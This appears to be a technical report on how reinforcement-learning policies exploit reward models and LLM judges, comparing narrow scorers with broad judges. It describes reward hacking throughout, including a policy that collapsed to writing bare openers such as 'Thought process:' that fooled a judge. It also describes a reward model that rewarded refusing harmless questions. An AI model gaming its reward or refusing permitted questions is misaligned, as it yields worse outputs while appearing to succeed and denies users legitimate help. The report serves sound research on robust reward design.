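# Task-Specific Reward Models and Task-General Judges as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning: Which Is Harder to Exploit

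## Rerankers, reward models and judges, and how their scores train a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score a sum or a piece of code by comparing the final number with a known result or by running tests. Essays, summaries and advice can't be checked this way, so developers often use a second model to score them. This can be a specialist trained on labelled examples of one task or a broad judge meant for many tasks. Which of the two is harder to exploit, meaning that it leaves the model in training fewer ways to raise its score without writing anything better?

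The policy is the model being trained, and a scorer is any model that rates outputs. Most names for scorers describe a job more than a kind of model. A reranker picks the best of several existing outputs. A reward model supplies the score, or reward, in reinforcement learning. A verifier decides whether an answer is correct, with or without a reference answer. A judge is a language model that rates outputs by following written instructions or criteria.

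One model can serve several of these purposes. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) turned eight web-search rerankers, which rank documents, into relevance judges with one small change, either a cut-off on the score or a prompt to generate a label. The converted rerankers beat UMBRELA, a leading judge built on a large language model, in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. Research is divided along similar lines. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found that work on reward models and work on evaluation metrics, which score finished systems, use different words for the same methods, and that citations between the two fields make up less than 10% of the total.

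### Choosing an output and changing the policy

A system can use scores to choose among existing outputs. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n outputs for one prompt, and the system keeps the one the scorer rates highest. The policy's weights don't change, so the next prompt starts from the same policy. When the scorer overrates some odd kind of answer, the mistake matters only if the policy writes one among the n outputs. A larger n makes that more likely, so reranking is still vulnerable to a scorer's errors, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

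Unlike best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning uses the score to change the policy, which lets the policy move towards the scorer's errors. Suppose one answer in a thousand opens with a phrase the scorer overrates. With best-of-16, such an answer is available to pick for about 1.6% of prompts, however long the system runs. Under reinforcement learning, every high score for the phrase makes it a little more common in the next batch, where it receives more high scores.

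*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between the quality developers want, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy reward, the score used in training. The two tend to rise together early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial features can dominate the score. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through the scorer's errors instead of through better outputs. To detect it, experimenters need a gold standard, a more trusted measure of quality that they keep out of training. Over-optimisation means training against the proxy past the point where true quality starts to fall.

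This is why a scorer's static accuracy, how often it is right on a fixed set of outputs, can be a misleading guide to how well it will work as a reward. The fixed set comes from policies that never trained against that scorer. Two scorers with the same accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. Wrongly rejecting a good answer wastes a useful example, while wrongly accepting a bad one rewards an error that the policy can then repeat, so the false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that a scorer accepts) is worth examining separately.

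The Chinese company DeepSeek trained *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) using fixed rules as rewards for mathematics, code and logic. It rejected learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale training. For general requests, it had no such rules and used learned models of helpfulness and safety. It used those rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer exposure risked hacking.

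### From comparisons to a score

Many reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the Bradley–Terry model as the most common kind. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first answer is the preferred one. Training then minimises this loss:

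loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r₊ is the score of the preferred answer and r₋ the score of the rejected one. If the model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the implied probability of the recorded preference is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the model swaps the two scores, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70, so the pair has a much larger effect on the model's update.

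Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give a loss of 0.20, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. A score of 2.0 for a recipe and 2.0 for a proof therefore may not represent the same quality. The loss is also the same whatever causes the difference, so if the preferred answers in a dataset happen to be longer, a model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

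DeepSeek took precautions against that when it built its helpfulness model. Its researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times in randomised order, then averaged the verdicts and dropped pairs with small differences. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the whole set of 66,000 pairs. Their safety model is pointwise, so it needed no comparisons and learned from single responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

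### From a score to an update

To update the policy from scores, many of the experiments on exploitation use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead estimates it from the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

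The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and the scorer rates each answer. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's "advantage". An update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can go. The policy writes new answers, and the process repeats.

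If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the scorer overrates every answer by 0.3, the advantages stay the same, because the average also rises by 0.3. An error that favours one answer does change them. If the worst answer opens with a confident phrase and the scorer therefore gives it 0.7 instead of 0.1, its advantage rises from −1.41 to +0.30, while those of the two middling answers fall to −0.90. The update then reinforces the worst answer and discourages two better ones.

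So GRPO still works when a scorer's scale drifts from prompt to prompt, which suits reward models trained on comparisons, as DeepSeek's researchers pointed out. But if the scorer misranks answers to the same prompt, the policy learns from those mistakes. A group with identical scores provides no training signal. In *Re3Rank* (2026), which used a reranker's frozen scorer as the reward, 73% of the eight-output groups had identical scores.

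GRPO also includes a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. In principle, this keeps the policy near the kinds of output the scorer was trained on. How closely depends on the penalty's weight, which *DeepSeekMath* set at 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* at 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the policy to its starting point. The other remedy is to keep the scorer up to date. DeepSeek's researchers expected an old reward model to become inadequate as the policy changed, so they tried a version of the loop that retrains the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, mixed with 10% older data.

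### Four properties that are easy to confuse

This report distinguishes task-specific scorers from task-general judges by the breadth of their training data, though published comparisons often vary other things at the same time. A task-specific scorer is trained on labelled outputs from one dataset or one kind of task, while a task-general judge is meant for many. Breadth includes both the range of subjects and the range of evaluation tasks. DeepSeek's helpfulness model was trained on many kinds of everyday requests, but only to judge which answer is more helpful. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes judges, called FARE, that are broader in both respects. They were trained on 2.5 million samples from mathematics, code, tool use and other areas, covering five tasks: comparing two answers, finding faulty steps, rating a single answer, and checking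 correctness with and without a reference.

The two FARE judges have 8 billion and 20 billion parameters and share the same training mixture. Policies trained with them as verifiers in reinforcement learning were 8.8% and 14.1% better, respectively, than one trained with simple string matching. The difference between the judges must come from their size or the models they started as, since their training was equally broad. A small specialist can sometimes beat a much larger general model. On difficult pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, Gehrmann found that CometKiwi, a translation metric with 550 million parameters, picked the better one 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, CometKiwi did worse, at 59% against GPT-4o's 77%.

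Scorers also differ in the form of their output. A discriminative scorer outputs only a label or a number, usually because its builders replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next word with one that produces a score. A generative scorer writes text before its verdict or as its verdict. Broad judges are often generative, so the effects of breadth and written reasoning are easy to confuse, but a scorer can have one without the other. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, ThinkPRM writes long chains of reasoning but trained only on mathematics, while ArmoRM outputs only numbers and trained on a mixture of general chat data. In experiments that started both kinds of scorer from the same model, the generative one tended to choose better answers. When picking among 32 answers to problems from the MATH benchmark, it reached 44.6% accuracy, against about 39% for the discriminative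 one. These experiments tested reranking, so they don't show what happens when a policy trains against either kind of scorer.

A verifier with a reference answer mostly has to decide whether two answers match, instead of working out whether an answer is right, which can be as hard as answering the original question. The FARE judges had reference answers in the reinforcement learning experiment, so their success there is only weak evidence of how they would do on open-ended writing, where no reference exists.

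### The two claims to test

The term "task-general judge" can mean either an off-the-shelf language model instructed to evaluate or a model trained further on many evaluation tasks, and the two can behave differently. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), GPT-4o and RISE-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model with extra training as a judge, each picked the best and worst of a policy's sampled answers. The policy did better when trained on RISE-32B's pairs than on GPT-4o's. The pairs stayed fixed during training, so the policy had little chance to learn to exploit either judge's weaknesses.

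One argument for broad judges is that narrow scorers transfer badly to tasks outside their training data, and that policies exploit them as a result. Liu and colleagues support the point about transfer. They judge that reward models, especially discriminative ones, generalise poorly, and that developers must either train a new one for each setting or accept bad scores. However, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test in which reward models from different datasets and base models reranked 16 answers from another model. All 18 combinations beat a random pick, and some cross-dataset combinations did so by as much as 13 percentage points. This shows that narrow scorers can transfer, although a random pick is a low bar and the policy was not training against the scores.

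The other claim is that broad judges resist exploitation. Liu and colleagues suggest that generalist reward models might be a fundamental fix for poor transfer. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that broadly trained judges handle unfamiliar tasks and criteria better and show less of the common biases. In their own experiment, a policy trained with the broad judge FARE-20B did 9.4% better, in relative terms, than one trained with a verifier specialised in the same kind of questions. They measured this on separate benchmarks, so the gain was more than a higher score from the judge. But the run lasted only 120 updates, compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained on rule-based rewards alone. A weakness that takes a long time to find might not have shown up.

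There is also direct evidence against the claim in its simple form. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained against Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model acting as judge, ended up writing little more than openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. Similar weaknesses turned up in other models, including leading commercial ones, and even when the judge had a reference answer. Because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was an off-the-shelf judge, the result doesn't show whether further training on many evaluation tasks would have prevented the collapse.

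## Why a scorer trained on one dataset misjudges another task

A scorer learns whatever features separate answers labelled good from those labelled bad in its training data. Some of these features reflect real quality, while others reflect who wrote the answers and how the labellers compared them. Both kinds predict the label on new answers from the same dataset, so they are hard to tell apart there. On another task, the features that don't reflect quality may be useless or may lead the scorer to favour worse answers.

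### Comparisons the loss leaves out

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the comparisons in the dataset. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, made this precise by proving that the loss splits into two parts:

loss = C + Z × (average over compared pairs of the KL divergence between recorded and implied preference)

The constants C and Z don't depend on the scorer. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the probability that labellers prefer one answer to the other in the data and the probability that the scores imply. The loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the scorer can rank a pair that never appears either way without changing the loss. Even when the data fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, training is guaranteed to recover the true preferences only for the pairs that labellers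 compared.

Suppose labellers compare four answers to the same prompt, A with B and C with D, and prefer A and C. Scores of 2 for A and C and 1 for B and D fit these judgements well. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D leaves the loss unchanged, but D now outranks A by 6 to 2, even though D lost its only comparison. A few comparisons between the two pairs would determine how their scores should relate. Pukdee and colleagues find that the amount of data a scorer needs depends mainly on the connectivity of the comparisons and the size of the score differences.

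A neural network scores answers using features that many answers share, so it can rank unfamiliar pairs, often sensibly, by extrapolating from other pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a model predicts preferences on the kinds of answers in its training data and how well it predicts them on answers an optimised policy writes. Moving a scorer to a new task creates a similar gap before any policy has trained against it.

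### The length shortcut

Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of the pairs in dataset A but in only 20% of the pairs in task B. A scorer that always picks the longer answer is right 80% of the time on A but only 20% of the time on B, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Training on A makes the longer answer's score higher by ln 4, or 1.39, because that difference implies a probability of 0.8. The average loss on A is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a scorer that gives every answer the same score. On B, the same difference results in a loss of 1.33.

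Letting the scorer also detect a real sign of quality may not help. Suppose it can tell which answer addresses the question more fully, and the fuller answer is better in 75% of pairs on both A and B. Suppose also that length and fullness are independent once we know which answer is better. Training on A then gives the fuller answer a lead of ln 3, or 1.10, which is smaller than the 1.39 lead for the longer answer. The scorer therefore picks the longer answer even when the two clues disagree, and still gets 80% on A and 20% on B. A scorer that ignored length would get 75% on both, but a developer who compared the two scorers on held-out data from A would choose the one that fails on B.

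Real datasets are less extreme. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one in six preference datasets. The figure was 59% in Anthropic's helpfulness data, 56% in two other helpfulness datasets, and 43%, 38% and 34% in three harmlessness datasets. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore be right 25 percentage points less often on the last dataset than on the first. That is a large drop, but a scorer gains less from relying on a rule that is right 59% of the time than on one that is right 80% of the time.

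Refusing to answer can also be a shortcut. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a harmlessness reward model that gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, kept out of training, gave the same refusals low scores. The problem didn't arise on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts where refusing is correct. The harmlessness model probably overrated refusals because refusal predicts the label well among harmful prompts, and its training data had too few harmless prompts for it to learn the exception.

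### Answers from a few models

Many preference datasets contain answers from a small set of language models, and a scorer can learn to recognise those models' habits. Pukdee and colleagues' theory covers a simple case, in which the preferred answers to a prompt come from one source and the rejected answers, independently, from another. The best-fitting score for an answer is then

score = log(probability that the first source writes it / probability that the second source writes it)

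A scorer trained to separate a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's learns to identify which model wrote an answer. If a stock phrase appears in 30% of the stronger model's answers and 3% of the weaker model's, the phrase alone adds ln 10, or about 2.3 points, to an answer's score, whether or not it makes the answer better. A third model that uses the phrase in its bad answers would get the same bonus.

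Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tested reward models on answers from language models that were not represented in the training data. They trained the reward models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers by 17 language models, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They then tested the reward models on new prompts, using answers from the same 17 language models in one test and from four others in a second. Agreement with ArmoRM's rankings fell from 0.705 in the first test to 0.587 in the second on Kendall's tau, a measure that is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Both tests used new prompts, so the change in language models accounts for the drop.

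Which model wrote the answers matters even when it gives no clue to which answer is correct. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on pairs of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. A single model wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one incorrect. Older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, wrote one set of answers, and newer models, which solved 42% to 50%, wrote another. The researchers trained nine judges on each set, one for each combination of three base models and three training methods.

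All nine judges trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Newer models' mistakes could be harder to spot, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the training data was at fault. A second comparison controlled for difficulty by testing judges on the same newer answers. Those trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

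Transfer in the other direction was better. On older models' answers, judges trained on newer data scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on older data. A developer who retrains a judge on recent answers therefore loses little performance on older ones.

Judges were also less accurate on new questions from the same dataset. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to both questions they had trained on and questions they had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases, by as much as 10.2 points, and the largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, tended to lose the most. This may be because a judge remembers the correct answers to its training questions and checks new attempts against them, which is easier than working out whether an unfamiliar answer is right. The pattern was similar on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice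 questions in 14 subjects. The problem remained even though these judges could explain their reasoning first.

### Different ideas of a good answer

Datasets labeled "helpfulness" can record different things. In Anthropic's data, people chose between two answers. HelpSteer3 contains graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback derives its preferences from GPT-4's ratings on several criteria. Harmlessness datasets also differ. PKU-SafeRLHF labels which of two answers is safer, while RAIL combines several criteria for responsible AI.

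Le and colleagues mainly studied reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but they also trained some on each dataset's own labels for comparison. Those models show how well a narrow scorer transfers when it learns from the best labels the dataset can provide. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

| Trained on | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other two |
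|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | Anthropic Helpful 61.0%, UltraFeedback 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | HelpSteer3 67.8%, UltraFeedback 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | HelpSteer3 71.3%, Anthropic Helpful 64.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | PKU-SafeRLHF 92.6%, RAIL 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | Anthropic Harmless 64.9%, RAIL 81.2% |
| RAIL | 91.1% | Anthropic Harmless 70.2%, PKU-SafeRLHF 96.5% |

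Some datasets are harder than others, so the fairest comparison is between models tested on the same dataset. On Anthropic Helpful, for instance, the model trained on HelpSteer3 got 61.0% and the one trained on Anthropic's own data got 72.6%. Across all such comparisons, including those for a second family of models, the model trained on a different dataset scored 5.2 points lower on average. The gap was about 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness ones.

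In one case, models trained on other datasets did better than the model trained on the dataset being tested. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test set, the model trained on RAIL beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by about seven points, even though RAIL is the smallest of the six datasets, and the model trained on Anthropic Harmless beat it too. Both RAIL and PKU-SafeRLHF tend to prefer the shorter answer, but always choosing the shorter one would be right only about 62% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the RAIL model must have learned something more useful than length. In the opposite direction, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF was almost ten points behind on RAIL. A shared subject is therefore not enough to predict how well a scorer trained on one dataset will work on another.

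Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, answer styles, authors and labelling rules all changed together from one dataset to the next, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the scorer's errors.

A scorer with a fixed standard for good answers also makes errors when a prompt requires a different kind of answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on prompts that each make only one of several candidate answers suitable, along with two paraphrases of every prompt. The best of 24 leading reward models picked the right answer only 49.27% of the time. Most reward model benchmarks assume a single shared preference, so a high score on them can hide this weakness.

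### From mathematics to law

Reasoning tasks show the effect of subject matter more clearly, because correctness depends less on taste. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and most such models are trained on mathematics. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (*VersaPRM*, 2025) tested several of them on college-level multiple-choice questions from the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. They drew 150 questions per subject, then removed 41 duplicates.

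For each question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote multiple solutions, and the process reward model gave each solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. Plain majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted majority voting weights each solution's vote by its score, so any gain over the plain vote comes from the scorer. The table shows these gains for two mathematics scorers, with 16 solutions per question.

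| Subject | Plain majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The scorers transferred to subjects whose questions involve calculation, and Math-Shepherd even produced a larger gain in physics than in mathematics. Both scorers barely improved results in biology, history and philosophy.

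A scorer that looks harmless in a weighted vote can be a poor choice for selecting an answer by itself. If the scores carry no information, the weights in a weighted vote are roughly equal on average, so the result is close to that of the plain vote. Best-of-n uses only the scorer to select an answer, and with this method the mathematics scorers failed to beat the plain vote outside mathematics, even in related subjects such as physics and chemistry.

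Zeng and colleagues then trained a scorer, VersaPRM, on labelled solutions from all the subjects. To check that it had learned more than MMLU-Pro's question format, they also trained two smaller versions on equal amounts of this data, one with only mathematics questions and one with a random mixture of subjects. The version trained on the mixture did better on other subjects and slightly better on mathematics too. Both versions had seen the same format, so the improvement came from the range of subjects.

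*ContextPRM* (2025) tried to make a scorer trained on one subject work better on others. Its scorer sees the question, the previous step and the current step, and learns whether the current step follows. An ordinary process reward model sees the whole solution so far and learns whether the latest step is correct. The experimenters trained each scorer on one subject and tested it on all of them. The average gain over plain majority voting was 3.6% after training on psychology, 3.4% on philosophy, 2.9% on health, 1.7% on physics and 1.2% on history. VersaPRM, trained on every subject, gained 2.7% in subjects far from mathematics.

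So a scorer with narrow training can transfer well if it learns something the subjects have in common. *ContextPRM* attributes the differences to how much logical argument each subject's solutions contain, which is plausible but hard to confirm from so few subjects. All the scorers also started from a model already trained on a large set of labelled mathematics steps, so the one trained on psychology had trained on two subjects. This may be why physics, which resembles mathematics, added so little.

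The same work gives a rare measurement of how much labels depend on the labelling convention. The experimenters relabelled VersaPRM's 84,098 training solutions using criteria that gave more weight to whether each step followed from the last. The first labelled error moved to an earlier step in 43% of the solutions, and a quarter of the solutions previously labelled error-free were now labelled as containing an error. Part of this change may come from the labelling model, since the experimenters used GPT-4o mini, whereas Zeng and colleagues had used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

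Yet the new labels alone improved accuracy by only 0.84% in subjects far from mathematics. The new training method alone improved it by 1.07%. Combining the two improved it by 4.3% but lowered accuracy in mathematics by 2.2%. Labels that look very different can evidently produce similar scorers, at least when the scorer's inputs and training method stay the same.

### What changes inside the scorer

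Hong and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way a discriminative reward model computes its score. The model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights. The score can be written as

score = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ

where ‖w‖ is the length, or norm, of the weight vector, ‖h‖ is the norm of the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between them. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected scores grows. In these experiments ‖w‖ stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the gap grew through changes in the hidden states, whose norms became more and more spread out.

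The norm of the hidden state multiplies the cosine, so two answers with the same cosine of 0.5 but norms of 4 and 8 score 2 and 4. Hong and colleagues found that the typical range of norms shifted when an ordinary reward model was given unfamiliar prompts and answers. An unfamiliar style can therefore raise or lower a score even if the direction of the hidden state stays the same.

To test the explanation, they added a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch. A batch with scores of +10 and −10 gets no penalty, so the penalty doesn't directly limit the spread of scores. Still, the norms varied much less, and agreement with ArmoRM improved on both new prompts and new authors. A different loss that pushed the scores further apart reduced accuracy, as the explanation predicts. But dividing the scores by their overall size, which removes the effect of the norm,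 gave worse results in every test, so the norm must also contain useful information.

The evidence is weaker for new tasks than for new authors. On RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy was nearly unchanged, going from 70.1% to 70.0%.

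Le and colleagues studied a related change, the drift of hidden states away from those of the original language model. They proposed that training on one dataset can overwrite features useful elsewhere, so they penalised this drift in reward models trained on HelpSteer3 with a weaker model's labels. Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 54.4% to 61.2% for a Llama model but fell from 59.4% to 56.8% for a Qwen model. The improved Llama score only matches the 61.0% that model reached with HelpSteer3's own labels, so limiting the drift didn't close the gap between the two datasets.

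Nearly all these results measure static accuracy or selection among existing answers. Le and colleagues tested best-of-4 selection on UltraFeedback, using models trained on a weaker model's labels. The model trained on UltraFeedback chose the best answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the one trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful. They left reinforcement learning for future work, as did Zeng and colleagues.

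Hong and colleagues trained two policies from a small Qwen model, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model that had the penalty on average scores. Each policy's score from its own reward model rose steadily. ArmoRM's rating of the policy trained with the penalised model also kept rising, but its rating of the other policy levelled off in the second half of training. Both the reward models' training data and the policies' prompts came from UltraFeedback, so the experiment shows that a scorer's errors can limit a policy's improvement even without a change of task.

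## Why a good reranker can be a poor reward

A reranker only has to choose which answer to put first for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, every answer's score affects the update, so a scorer can rerank well and still be a poor reward. Some of the trouble appears even in reranking, because the highest-scoring answer is often one the scorer has overrated.

### Selection favours errors

Suppose a scorer's rating of an answer equals the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The ratings then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of best-of-16 has an expected rating of 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50, but an expected true quality of only 1.25.

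The other half of the rating is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors:

expected true quality = rating × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With an error variance of 9, the fraction falls from a half to a tenth. The winner's expected rating more than doubles, but its true quality drops to 0.56.

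| Error variance | Pairs in the right order | Best-of-16: rating | Best-of-16: true quality | Best-of-1,000: rating | Best-of-1,000: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 9 | 60% | 5.58 | 0.56 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

Even the worst of these scorers is useful, and it becomes more useful as the number of candidates grows. Errors of this kind reduce the gain from selection but never turn it into a loss. True quality does sometimes fall under heavy optimisation, so the errors of real scorers must differ from these.

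### What makes quality fall

A very high rating can come from very high quality or from a very large error. When errors follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, an error of 6 is about 245 times less likely than an error of 5. Large errors are then so rare that an extra point of rating almost always comes partly from higher quality.

Other distributions have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more common. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, an error of 51 is only about 8% less likely than an error of 50. A huge error alone can then explain a huge rating, so the rating carries almost no information about quality.

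*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n when quality has an upper limit and rating errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, the chosen answer keeps getting better as n grows. With Laplace errors, where each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually falls back to the average for a randomly picked answer. A stronger correlation between ratings and quality delays that fall but doesn't prevent it.

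Quality can even fall below average if the scorer makes larger errors on bad answers. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. The scorer's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. About 2% of bad answers score above 4, compared with about one in a billion good answers. With enough candidates, the highest-scoring one is almost certain to be bad. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, the scorer failed despite a rank accuracy of 0.83.

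Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such failures because they average over all answers, while selection depends on the few that score highest. With 64 candidates, the selected answer falls in the top 1% of the scorer's score distribution almost half the time.

Gui and colleagues found that such declines were rare across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and occurred only in code generation. They also tested four reward models on mathematics problems with 256 answers each. No model showed a clear decline when it had both the question and the answer. When a reward model called Tulu had only the answer, its best n on one set of problems fell from 64 to 4, and the share of correct choices dropped by six percentage points between n = 4 and n = 256.

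Heavy-tailed errors would be a more serious problem in reinforcement learning. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. But the reward models they measured appeared to have light tails. A more likely cause of the declines seen in training is that errors grow as the policy moves away from the scorer's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer that has learned to score longer answers higher and continues to do so after extra length stops helping.

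### The rise and fall of true quality

To trace this decline without paying people to judge every answer, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

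They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.35 at n = 16 and 2.43 at n = 1,000. Two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Both depend on the scorer and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

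The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or roughly best-of-1,400, and fall to zero at d = 5. Halving β would double both the height of the peak and the value of d at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise, as in the selection example, makes true quality rise more slowly than the proxy reward, and α reflects this. They attribute β mostly to errors on responses outside the scorer's training data. Larger scorers had a smaller β, and under reinforcement learning α was nearly the same for all sizes. The benefit of a larger scorer therefore came almost entirely from a weaker decline in true quality.

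More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't improve it. There was also weak evidence that two scorers with the same loss on held-out data were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. Static tests may therefore be more informative when the scorers share an architecture and a data source.

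Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n reranking for the same improvement, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on but reached a higher peak gold score. In this experiment, increasing the proxy score by reinforcement learning was not clearly more harmful than increasing it by the same amount through reranking.

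Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Replacing the reward model during training looks more promising in theory. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, splitting the same total d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.39βd. New reward models would reduce the losses described by β but not the ordinary noise in α.

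The prompts in these experiments covered a broad range of instructions, and the scorers had trained on answers to the same kinds of prompt. Quality still rose and then fell, so a wide range of prompts is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. The experiments can't show how far the gold model differed from human judgement, because any error it passed on to the smaller scorers through its labels would count as true quality.

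### How much optimisation the data can support

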